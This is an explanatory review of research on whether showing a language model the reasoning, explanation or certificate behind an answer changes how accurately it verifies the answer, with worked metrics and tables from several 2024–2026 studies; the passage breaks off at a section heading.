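# Does the form of an explanation or proof affect how well a language model can verify an answer?

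## What is a verifier given to check, and how is its accuracy measured?

Some of a large language model's answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read as smoothly as the right ones. Developers therefore have a second model check the first, for example to grade it on a test or to pick one of several attempts at an answer. The *generator* is the model that proposes an answer, and the *verifier* decides whether to accept it. The verifier can be another model, a second call to the same model, a person or an ordinary program. A *witness* is anything the generator gives with its answer to show that the answer is right.

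### One problem in several formats

Suppose the question is whether 221 is a prime number, meaning that no whole number except 1 and 221 divides it. The generator can give a *bare answer*, the single word "no", which leaves the verifier to work out the problem itself. The generator can add an *explanation*, which is a witness in ordinary language, such as "2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 all leave a remainder, but 13 goes into 221 exactly 17 times". The verifier can follow this reasoning, but it must still judge whether the sentences are true and whether they settle the question. Or the generator can provide a *certificate*, which is a witness that a fixed procedure can check without judgement. Here, the numbers 13 and 17 are a certificate. The verifier multiplies them and accepts the answer if the product is 221 and both numbers are greater than 1.

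The difference matters most when the generator is wrong, because an explanation can contain only true statements and still reach a false conclusion, which cannot happen with a certificate that is checked by multiplication. Suppose the generator answers "yes, 221 is prime" and explains that the number is odd, its digits add up to 5, it does not end in 0 or 5, and neither 7 nor 11 divides it. All of these statements are true, but the list omits the next prime, 13, which does divide 221. A verifier that checks each statement but misses the omission will accept the wrong answer.

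Other formats lie between these. The table gives them roughly from least to most checkable.

| Format | What comes with "221 is not prime" | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Nothing | Solve the problem itself |
| Explanation | A short account of which primes fail and which one divides 221 | Judge whether each sentence is true and whether the argument is complete |
| Reasoning trace | The generator's full working, false starts included | The same, over a longer text, part of which the generator later dropped |
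| Explanation divided into modules | One module showing that 13 × 17 = 221, another showing that a number with such a divisor is not prime | Judge each module separately, taking the results it relies on as given |
| Quoted source | A line from a printed table of factors | Confirm that the quotation is genuine and bears on the question, and decide whether to trust the table |
| Certificate | The numbers 13 and 17 | Multiply |
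| Formal proof | The claim and its proof in a programming language for mathematics, such as Lean | Run the proof checker, and confirm that the formal claim matches the question |

The order is approximate in places. A reasoning trace contains more information than a short explanation, but its length can also make errors harder to find. A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the source, but the verifier still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is correct. A formal proof is a very general kind of certificate, since it can cover claims that a simple calculation can't settle.

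Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that a program can check formal proofs because each step has exactly one meaning and the proof is divided into self-contained units with stated premises and conclusions. An explanation divided into modules has the second property and aims to approximate the first, but it is written in ordinary language, so a verifier still has to judge each unit.

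Even a certificate covers only the claim it was made for. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that substituting a proposed solution into an equation shows that it is a solution, but not whether the generator missed others. If the task is to find every number whose square is 9, the answer "3" passes the substitution check but omits -3.

### Where the idea of a witness comes from

The term comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 13 is a witness for the question "Does 221 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" Finding a witness can be much harder than checking one. Multiplying two candidate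 factors is quick, but researchers widely believe that factoring a large number takes an ordinary computer very long. The definition also requires that no proposed witness passes the check when the true answer is "no", a guarantee that explanations in ordinary language lack. For example, 223 is prime, so no pair of whole numbers greater than 1 multiplies to 223.

In *Networks of Networks*, Davis, Hanin and colleagues (2024) applied this way of thinking to *compound systems*, which combine several model calls, often with programs and other tools. In their design, several generators each produce an "answer-witness pair", and a verifier goes through the pairs until it accepts one. They work out mathematically when this beats a single generator, and test it. The abstract lists "the impact of witness format on verifiability" among the paper's takeaways for practitioners, but the body of the paper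 does not discuss it. None of the experiments, which cover factoring, guessing a hidden number and exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, compares one format with another.

The July 2024 paper named the question but had no data on it. Later experiments vary what the verifier sees. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compare verdicts on answers alone with verdicts on answers plus reasoning. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares four explanation formats, using human checkers.

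### Three tasks that share the name "verification"

In the literature, "verification" refers to at least three tasks, and a high score on one is a poor predictor of scores on the others. Readers therefore need to know which task the verifier was doing before they compare numbers from such papers.

In the simplest case, the verifier receives only a question and an answer, with or without a witness, and must decide whether that answer is one of the correct ones. Anyone who uses a model because they do not know the answer is in the same position.

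In matching, the verifier also receives a reference answer, known to be right, and only has to decide whether the generator's answer is equivalent to it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for grading question-answering systems, in which the verifier is supposed to go by the reference. Matching is usually much easier than judging an answer without a reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested the large model DeepSeek v3 on both tasks, using answers to hard competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. It measured agreement with the true verdicts by Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters, several hundred times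 smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, ran the comparison in the other direction. Their benchmark has 2,000 responses, half of them right, and they took the reference away from twelve models that had been using it. Eleven of the twelve lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, one of the best with the reference, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. (The twelfth was a very small model that did worse than a coin toss either way.)

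Comparing an answer with a reference is sometimes harder than checking it directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph, a set of points joined by lines, that contains a loop. Looking for a loop is simple, while matching the graph to a reference means finding out whether one is a relabelled copy of the other. Many different graphs would also be right, so a correct one might not match the reference. But for most questions with a reference, the verifier can skip the witness and compare the answers, so the format of a witness matters mainly where there is no reference.

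In fault-finding tasks, the verifier reads a solution in steps and says where it goes wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 200 solutions that leading models of 2025 wrote to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, and marked a step wrong even if its only fault was relying on an earlier mistake. The benchmark scores the verifier on labelling each step, on the verdict its step labels give on the whole solution, and on naming the first faulty step. GPT-5, the best verifier tested, had balanced accuracies (explained below) of 86.5% on single steps, 89.7% on whole solutions and 70.6% on the first error; Gemini 2.5 Pro had 83.4%, 85.7% and 52.5%. Scores are highest on whole solutions partly because a verifier gets full credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the step it objected to was sound.

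### Acceptance rates and balanced accuracy

A verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, so measuring its accuracy requires two rates. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of right answers it accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a true acceptance rate of 100% and a false acceptance rate of 0%.

Papers use different names for these rates. Davis and colleagues borrow two terms from complexity theory. Their completeness is the true acceptance rate, and their soundness is the share of wrong answers rejected, so the false acceptance rate is one minus soundness. This is a weaker guarantee than soundness in complexity theory, which must hold against every possible witness. A measured false acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers that a particular generator produced, and a more persuasive generator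 can raise it even if the verifier stays the same. "False positive" is more confusing because papers use it for opposite errors. Zhu and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Barkallah and colleagues treat "contains an error" as the positive finding, so their false positive is a correct proof that the verifier flags as wrong.

The simplest measure of a verifier's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct, but this is misleading on easy questions, where most answers are right. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%. A second verifier that accepts 72 of the 90 right answers and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones scores 81%, although only this verifier catches any mistakes.

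*Balanced accuracy* repairs this by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (true acceptance rate + 1 − false acceptance rate)

The verifier that accepts everything scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as one that rejects everything or decides by coin toss. The careful verifier scores ½ × (80% + 90%) = 85%.

The problem appears in an experiment by Tu and colleagues. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, then used the same model as the verifier. It had answered 470 problems correctly and 30 incorrectly. Showing the verifier the reasoning, rather than just the answers, raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6% but lowered its balanced accuracy from about 68% to about 57%. Counts calculated from the reported percentages explain the difference. With the reasoning,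 the verifier accepted 469 of the right answers and 26 of the wrong ones, compared with 358 and 12 without it. Thirty wrong answers are too few for a precise estimate of balanced accuracy, but Tu and colleagues also warn that a test this easy can create an illusion of improvement.

Balanced accuracy can also hide a large gap between how often a verifier accepts correct work and how often it catches errors. Pandit and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which drops sharply when either is low. For GPT-5 judging single steps, balanced accuracy is 86.5% and the harmonic mean is 85.8%. For the older GPT-4.1, they are 56.2% and 24.7%. These last two scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones, which fits their observation that weak verifiers mark nearly every step correct.

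Zhu and colleagues also account for answers that are easy to judge without an explanation, since correct verdicts on those don't show that the explanation helped. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and by whether a verifier judged it correctly without seeing an explanation. Their score is the average accuracy across the four groups, with each group weighted equally.

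Anyone who acts on the answers a verifier accepts also needs to know what proportion of the answers it was given were right. Take a verifier with a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 10%. Given 100 answers of which 90 are right, it accepts 81 right answers and 1 wrong one. Given 100 answers to harder questions, of which only 10 are right, it accepts 9 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases, but half of the answers it accepts in the second case are wrong.

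## Does a verifier judge better when it sees the reasoning as well as the answer?

In most experiments, a language model that sees the reasoning behind answers accepts more of them, both right and wrong, and gets no better at telling right from wrong. A few strong models instead reject more of both. Either change can raise or lower the model's accuracy as a verifier, depending on what share of the answers were right, so the published accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing that share.

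### Ten verifiers, with and without the reasoning

Tu and colleagues ran their main experiment on 500 text questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions, which asks for single facts; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; GSM8K; and MATH500, a set of competition problems. Three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the answers. Up to ten verifiers judged each answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the generator's reasoning trace added. Seven of the verifiers were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Tu and colleagues class the other three (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) as strong because they are larger and answer such questions more accurately.

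The verifier was prompted to reply only "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if not. An "uncertain" reply therefore counts as a rejection even where the verifier would have called the answer probably right. The verifier also could not write out any reasoning before it replied.

The paper reports two kinds of error, both as shares of all answers. "Overconfidence" is the share that were wrong and accepted, and "conservativeness" the share that were right and rejected. To get acceptance rates, divide by the size of the group concerned:

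false acceptance rate = overconfidence ÷ share of answers that are wrong

true acceptance rate = 1 − conservativeness ÷ share of answers that are right

Qwen3-8B got 76.8% of its answers wrong on Natural Questions. When the same model verified those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its overconfidence from 38.2% to 65.8%. Its false acceptance rate therefore rose from about 50% (38.2 ÷ 76.8) to about 86% (65.8 ÷ 76.8). The table gives the same conversion for all ten verifiers.

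| Verifier (Natural Questions, answers by Qwen3-8B) | True acceptance rate, bare answer → with reasoning | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 67% → 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% → 94% | 50% → 81% | 67% → 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% → 94% | 75% → 80% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama3-8B | 90% → 97% | 77% → 92% | 56% → 52% |
| Llama3-70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 68% → 60% |
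| GLM4-32B | 97% → 99% | 61% → 83% | 68% → 58% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 78% → 64% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 81% → 74% |

All seven smaller models accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. The three strong models accepted fewer, but they also rejected more right answers, and only DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy improved. On HotpotQA, balanced accuracy fell for all nine verifiers with usable figures. It fell most for DeepSeek-V3.1, because the share of right answers it accepted dropped from 62% to 32%.

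Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of a verifier that improves on some measures and worsens on others when it sees the reasoning. Of the 500 answers, 116 were right and 384 wrong. When it saw only the answers, it accepted 105 of the right ones and 110 of the wrong ones. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted 65 right answers and 29 wrong ones. It thus made 81 fewer errors on wrong answers and 40 more on right ones, which raised its overall accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0%. Its balanced accuracy fell because that measure gives the two groups equal weight, and the 40 extra errors were 34% of the right answers while the 81 fewer errors were only 21% of the wrong ones. The reasoning did help a user who acts only on accepted answers, since 69% of the answers Claude accepted were now right, up from 49%. With Qwen3-8B as the verifier, that share fell from 34% to 25%.

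### Why reasoning looks helpful on easy questions

Agreement depends on the acceptance rates and on *p*, the share of answers that are right:

agreement = *p* × true acceptance rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

If Qwen3-8B and Claude kept their acceptance rates from Natural Questions on tests with other mixes of answers, their agreement would change as follows.

| Share of answers that are right | Qwen3-8B, bare answer → with reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, bare answer → with reasoning |
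|---|---|---|
| 23.2% (Natural Questions) | 58% → 33% | 76% → 84% |
| 50% | 67% → 55% | 81% → 74% |
| 94% (as in GSM8K) | 82% → 91% | 89% → 58% |

On GSM8K, greater leniency raised the agreement of all ten verifiers, not only that of Qwen3-8B. One verifier's agreement rose from 44.0% to 83.8% when it saw the reasoning. But accepting every answer unread would have scored 94.0%, and the best verifier, GLM4-32B, scored 95.0%. It accepted all 470 right answers and 25 of the 30 wrong ones.

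Tu and colleagues scored MATH500 twice, which allows a direct check. On the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were right, seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 85.0% to 86.6%. On a subset with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, it lowered the model's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. Five of the six verifiers tested on this subset did worse with the reasoning, including GPT-4o, which dropped from 95.7% to 90.0%. The exception was Llama3-8B, which improved from 52.9%, close to guessing, to 63.6%.

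### Whose reasoning the verifier reads

The strong verifiers' caution depended on the generator. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Natural Questions, its reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 17% to 87% and Claude's from 12% to 63%. All six verifiers tested on these answers became more lenient. Qwen3-14B's reasoning raised GPT-4o's rate by only 7 points and Qwen3-32B's raised it by 6, while Qwen3-8B's lowered it by 2.

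*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that verifiers have more trouble spotting the errors of stronger generators. But GPT-4o rejected DeepSeek's wrong answers quite reliably when it saw them without the reasoning, and less reliably when it saw both, so the generator's strength alone does not explain the DeepSeek result. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning seems plausible and well ordered even when it ends in a mistake.

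The Claude figures also need some caution because Claude's threshold for "certain" seems to have shifted between runs, so its exact rates may not carry over to another prompt. Claude replied "certain" to 43% of Qwen3-8B's bare answers to Natural Questions, but to only 14% of Qwen3-14B's and 12% of Qwen3-32B's, although the larger models were right more often. Reasoning cannot explain the drop, because Claude saw only the answers.

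Tu and colleagues also had the three Qwen3 models answer Natural Questions and state in the same reply whether they were certain. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers this way. A separate call to the same model accepted 61.7% when it saw the reasoning and 53.7% when it didn't. Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern, accepting 71.5% in the same reply, 70.9% in a separate call with the reasoning and 60.2% without it. With Qwen3-32B, seeing the reasoning hardly changed the separate call's acceptance rate (83.9% with it, 85.1% without), and the model was slightly stricter when judging in the same reply, at 79.5%. There is therefore little sign that these models favour an answer because it is their own, since a separate call that sees the same reasoning is about as lenient. Moving the check into a separate call gains little unless the reasoning is withheld.

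### Newer verifiers

The models in Tu and colleagues' experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, repeated the comparison with fourteen verifiers, some much more recent, on questions about images such as charts and medical scans. Their design is tighter in that they fixed each answer and attached different explanations to it, either the reasoning that came with the answer or a justification the generator wrote afterwards. The main set has 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones.

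Averaged over the fourteen verifiers, the true acceptance rate rose from 77% on bare answers to 87% with a justification and 88% with the reasoning. The false acceptance rate rose by a similar amount, from 58% to 70% and 71%. Balanced accuracy changed by about one point.

To separate leniency from skill, Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals. It measures skill as

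*d′* = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A verifier that only grows more lenient moves both positions up by the same amount, and *d′* stays where it was. The explanations shifted the average verifier clearly towards acceptance. The average change in *d′* was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

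By the same formula, *d′* on Natural Questions falls when the models see the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's drops from about 1.0 to 0.65, so it became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones as well as more lenient. Claude's drops from about 1.9 to 1.6, a modest loss compared with its large shift towards rejection. Even DeepSeek-V3.1's drops from about 1.5 to 1.4, although its balanced accuracy improved. On this measure, its apparent gain came from a better-placed threshold for accepting answers, which a stricter prompt might have achieved without the reasoning.

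In Cai and colleagues' experiment, explanations affected newer and larger models less, but most still became worse at rejecting wrong answers. With an explanation, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 percentage points for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. GPT-5.4, for example, accepted 73% of wrong answers with an explanation and 65% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted slightly fewer with an explanation (32%, down from 38%), but the difference was only six answers, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the model responds little to what an explanation contains. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, accepting fewer wrong answers (61%, down from 72%) and more right ones (83%, up from 77%). On a second set of images, however, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

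Explanations also made most of the verifiers more lenient on image questions. They might be expected to do less harm there because, unlike with text questions, the verifier has the evidence in front of it and can check the chart again. This result makes the finding on text seem less likely to be limited to older models.

### Does an explanation inform the verifier or replace its own work?

Any comparison between a bare answer and an answer with reasoning has a confound. A verifier that must reply with one word can't write down intermediate steps, and an explanation supplies them. If the verdicts improve, the explanation may have added new information, or it may only have supplied steps the verifier could have worked out itself. To separate these two effects, an experiment has to vary the explanation independently of how much reasoning the verifier does.

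Zhu and colleagues did this on a small scale. Three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged 40 answers to MATH500 problems, with and without the generator's explanation. They either replied at once with "Yes" or "No" or first wrote up to 256 tokens of their own working, which is roughly 200 words. The average accuracies were:

| | Immediate verdict | Own working first |
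|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| Answer with explanation | 84.8% | 90.8% |

The 55.0% comes almost entirely from how Zhu and colleagues chose the problems. They took ten from each of the four groups on which their score is based, and two of those groups contain answers that the models had misjudged without an explanation. Immediate verdicts had therefore failed on half of the items, so the score was bound to be near 50%. The 30-point jump to 84.8% overstates how much an explanation would help with ordinary answers. The selection also explains why this result seems to contradict the balanced MATH500 test of Tu and colleagues, where most verifiers got worse. That test did not deliberately include answers that the verifier had already misjudged.

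The other three cells are more informative. Verifiers were almost equally accurate whether they read an explanation and gave an immediate verdict or worked through the problem themselves. Doing both added only about six points, or seven verdicts out of 120. This is what we would expect if an explanation mostly replaces the verifier's own reasoning. But the models differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with its own working (90.0%) than with an explanation (79.5%), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better with an explanation (87.5%) than with its own working (77.5%), and GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.5% both ways. An explanation may help most when the verifier is poor at solving the problem itself, but each model judged only about 40 items, so each of these gaps amounts to about four verdicts.

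The study also had 19 university students judge the same items. They had passed a screening test, could not use paper or a calculator, and had up to four minutes per problem. Each saw eight bare answers and eight with explanations, and never saw the same problem in both forms. Their accuracy was 83.6% on bare answers and 80.9% with explanations, a difference of about four judgements out of about 150, which is well within chance. These students could already work out most of the problems, and the explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy.

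Agreement between models and students shows the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues measured it with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.065 when the models judged bare answers immediately, 0.481 when they did their own working first, and 0.501 when they read the explanation instead. An immediate verdict on a bare answer is therefore a poor baseline for claims about explanations, since a person would normally think before judging.

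A verifier may not need the reasoning to judge a mathematical answer, because the question already determines what the answer is. An explanation can save the verifier work but cannot supply a fact it had no way to reach. In an example from *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It answers 27, and its trace contains the false step that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29 instead of 1. A verifier that sees only the answer can still calculate the correct remainder, 3, and reject 27. Seeing the trace would also let it find the false step and restart the calculation from there, which helps to correct the answer but isn't needed to reject it.

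Factual questions are different because a verifier can't derive a date it doesn't know. The trace can give it information about how the generator reached its answer. In one example from Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answers that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the reference answer is 1957. The trace includes a remark that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, but ends with 1958. A verifier that sees only "1958" can't see this doubt.

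Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, measured how much reasoning helps in detecting wrong answers. They collected five responses per question from several older models, on eight datasets, and tried to predict when the majority answer was wrong. The baseline counted how many of the five answers matched. Their method also used a small language model to score how far the five lines of reasoning supported or contradicted one another. It beat the baseline by an average of 5.1 points in F1, a score that combines the share of wrong answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were wrong. In their opening example, four of five responses agree that an actor is American, but the correct answer is Canadian. The mistake can be detected from the reasoning because the responses name different actors. So the reasoning holds evidence that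 the answers lack, at least for a method that compares several attempts, but a verifier that reads one trace has nothing to compare it with.

New evidence from outside the generator can reduce both missed errors and false alarms, whereas an explanation from the generator usually reduces one and increases the other. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a verifier on answers that models had written from source documents. Giving the verifier the source increased the share of errors it found from 61% to 92% and reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer.

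### When the verifier borrows the generator's work

A verifier that relies on an explanation instead of doing its own work can repeat the generator's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined how this happens on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In 89% to 100% of the cases where the verifier accepted a wrong answer, it adopted the generator's rule and reran the generator's examples without trying the rule on the new grid. On programming tasks, the verifier ran only the test cases already in the transcript in 35% to 70% of false acceptances.

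An experiment with altered solutions suggests something similar for mathematics. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) took chains of reasoning and replaced only the final number with a wrong one. Of two recent verifiers, V4-Flash accepted 18% of these and Qwen3.6 accepted 34%. When the wrong value ran through the whole chain, so that the reasoning and the final number agreed, the rates rose to 25% and 54%. The second version contains more errors, so a verifier that solved the problem independently would not be expected to accept it more often. The higher rates would be expected if the verifiers were comparing the answer with the reasoning beside it.

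A verifier that can solve a problem can still be misled by a persuasive explanation if it does not use that ability. Cai and colleagues built a separate set of 70 easy questions, which their verifiers answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, and paired each with a wrong answer. The verifiers rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77% when a persuasive one was. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly itself, but its rejection rate still fell by about 7 percentage points when the explanations were added.

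Prompting the verifier to judge more carefully helps, but only in part. On the harder main set, the share of wrong answers it rejected rose by 13% in relative terms when it was told to answer the question itself first, and by 25% when it was told to judge conservatively. The effect varied by model, and the conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by almost 23 points but lowered another model's by a point. Cai and colleagues also had verifiers reason before giving a verdict, and tried several rating scales. Across these variants, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment. A verifier that can already see the explanation when it starts to reason may just follow the explanation's reasoning.

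The wording of the prompt also matters, sometimes more than the format of the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find flaws planted in chains of reasoning, including missing steps. With a general prompt, the verifier noticed 31% of the missing steps. A prompt that listed the possible kinds of error raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms on sound chains. When told to look specifically for missing steps, the verifier caught 90%, but it also objected to half of the sound chains. Since changing the prompt can shift detection by 48 points, a gap of five or ten points between two formats, measured with one prompt, is weak evidence about the formats.

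### When the verifier also has the right answer

Extra text does less harm when the verifier has a reference answer. The evidence comes from a second benchmark called *VerifyBench*, unrelated to the one by Yan and colleagues. Xuzhao Li, Xuchen Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,989 university-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology and had the model QwQ-32B answer them. The responses average about 4,500 tokens, and 45% are correct. Every verifier received the question, the reference answer, and either the final answer extracted from the response or the whole response.

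The best verifier, xVerify-9B-C, which was trained for this kind of matching, had an accuracy of 89.07% when given the final answer alone and 90.96% when given the full response. Its accuracy rose in physics (91.78% to 93.78%) and biology (89.16% to 89.96%) but fell slightly in chemistry (96.48% to 96.28%). Another specialised verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, could write its own reasoning before the verdict. It accepted 94% of the right answers when given only the final answer and 86% when given the full response.

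These effects are much smaller than the 36-point rise in Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate on Natural Questions, because a verifier with a reference answer does not have to rely on the reasoning to judge correctness. It can use the full response to work out what the final answer means, such as which unit a number is in or what a symbol stands for, and then compare that answer with the reference. Part of the small gain may also come from the labels. The human annotators used the full response when they decided whether an answer matched, so a verifier that sees only the extracted answer has to reproduce their judgments with less information.

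## Why does a fluent explanation lead a verifier to accept a wrong answer?

The verifier may treat fluent writing as a sign of truth. It may check only whether the steps fit together, which they can even when they build on an early mistake. It may have learned the same falsehoods as the generator. Or the explanation may leave out what really produced the answer, so the text contains no mistake to find. Of these possible reasons, the evidence is strongest for the second, that the verifier checks only whether the steps fit together. Shared falsehoods also matter, but mainly because they lead verifiers to accept wrong answers even without an explanation.

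### Making the reasoning less fluent

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of fluency by disrupting it. They added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start or end of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on a set of Natural Questions. The sentences gave the length of the year, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in the skeleton, and the largest ocean and highest mountain. In other versions, some or all of these sentences were false (for example, that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 100 days). The table shows the share of all answers, of which 44.8% were right, that each verifier accepted.

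| Verifier | Bare answer | Natural reasoning | True sentences at start | True sentences at end | False sentences at start | False sentences at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
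| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the natural reasoning, 18.4% when the true sentences came at the start and 39.2% when they came at the end. For Qwen3-8B, putting four irrelevant sentences at the start eliminated the effect of showing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that natural fluency is a key factor in misleading verifiers.

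The results combine right and wrong answers, so they cannot show that less fluent reasoning makes a verifier better at catching mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers although almost half were right, so it rejected nearly all the right ones too. GPT-4o accepted 18.4%, which means it accepted at most 41% of the right answers. It also accepted about as many answers with natural reasoning as with none, so the insertions had no boost from fluency to remove.

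The insertions also change more than fluency. Each sentence reads smoothly by itself, but a remark about bones in an answer about pop music suggests that something has gone wrong with the generator. The effect also depends on where the sentences appear, which would be unlikely if fluency alone drove the verdicts. GPT-4o dropped 30 points with the four sentences at the start and 9 with the same sentences at the end, and Qwen3-32B accepted slightly more answers with them at the end. Tu and colleagues suggest that an early oddity casts doubt on everything after it, as it might for a human reader.

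The presence of the inserted sentences mattered more than their truth. With one false sentence at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 18.4% to 13.4%, and with more false sentences it fell to 8.6% and then 7.8%. It rose to 23.4% in the last version, which was supposed to be entirely false. However, the paper's printed text for that version still has the true sentence about the Pacific, while the version before it has a false one there, so the two labels may be swapped.

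### Errors that stay consistent

In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B is asked who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns". Its reasoning first places the song on the wrong album, then gives a plausible story about a fan in the video and ends with a wrong name. Every later sentence is consistent with the ones before it, so a verifier that compares each step with the previous steps will find little wrong.

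*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* tests this more directly with altered solutions. Two of its three verifiers accepted a wrong final answer more often when the same wrong number appeared throughout the reasoning. When one number in the middle of the reasoning was changed and the right answer was left in place, the three verifiers accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The verifiers were prompted to put a strong emphasis on the reasoning, but the two larger ones seem mostly to have checked that the reasoning agreed with the answer.

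The size of the error also mattered, along with whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. When the wrong number ran through the reasoning, Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of answers that were within 1% of the correct value but only 26% of those that were more than double it. The third verifier, a model with 8 billion parameters, was not more likely to accept a wrong answer when the reasoning agreed with it. It accepted 62% of those solutions, compared with 71% of the ones in which only the final number was wrong. It is also unclear how serious the mid-solution edits were, because nobody checked whether later steps used the altered number.

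Together with the insertion experiment, these results suggest that verifiers react more to what looks out of place than to what is false. Four true but off-topic sentences lowered GPT-4o's score by 30 points, while a false number where a number was expected had no measurable effect on other verifiers. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed.

Some wrong solutions may have no visible inconsistency. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) used a lightweight checker to look for local contradictions while models reasoned about mathematics. The checker found at least one contradiction in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It could test only some kinds of claim, so it probably missed some contradictions. Even a perfect check for local contradictions could not establish whether a solution starts from valid premises or addresses the intended problem.

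### Stronger generators make less visible mistakes

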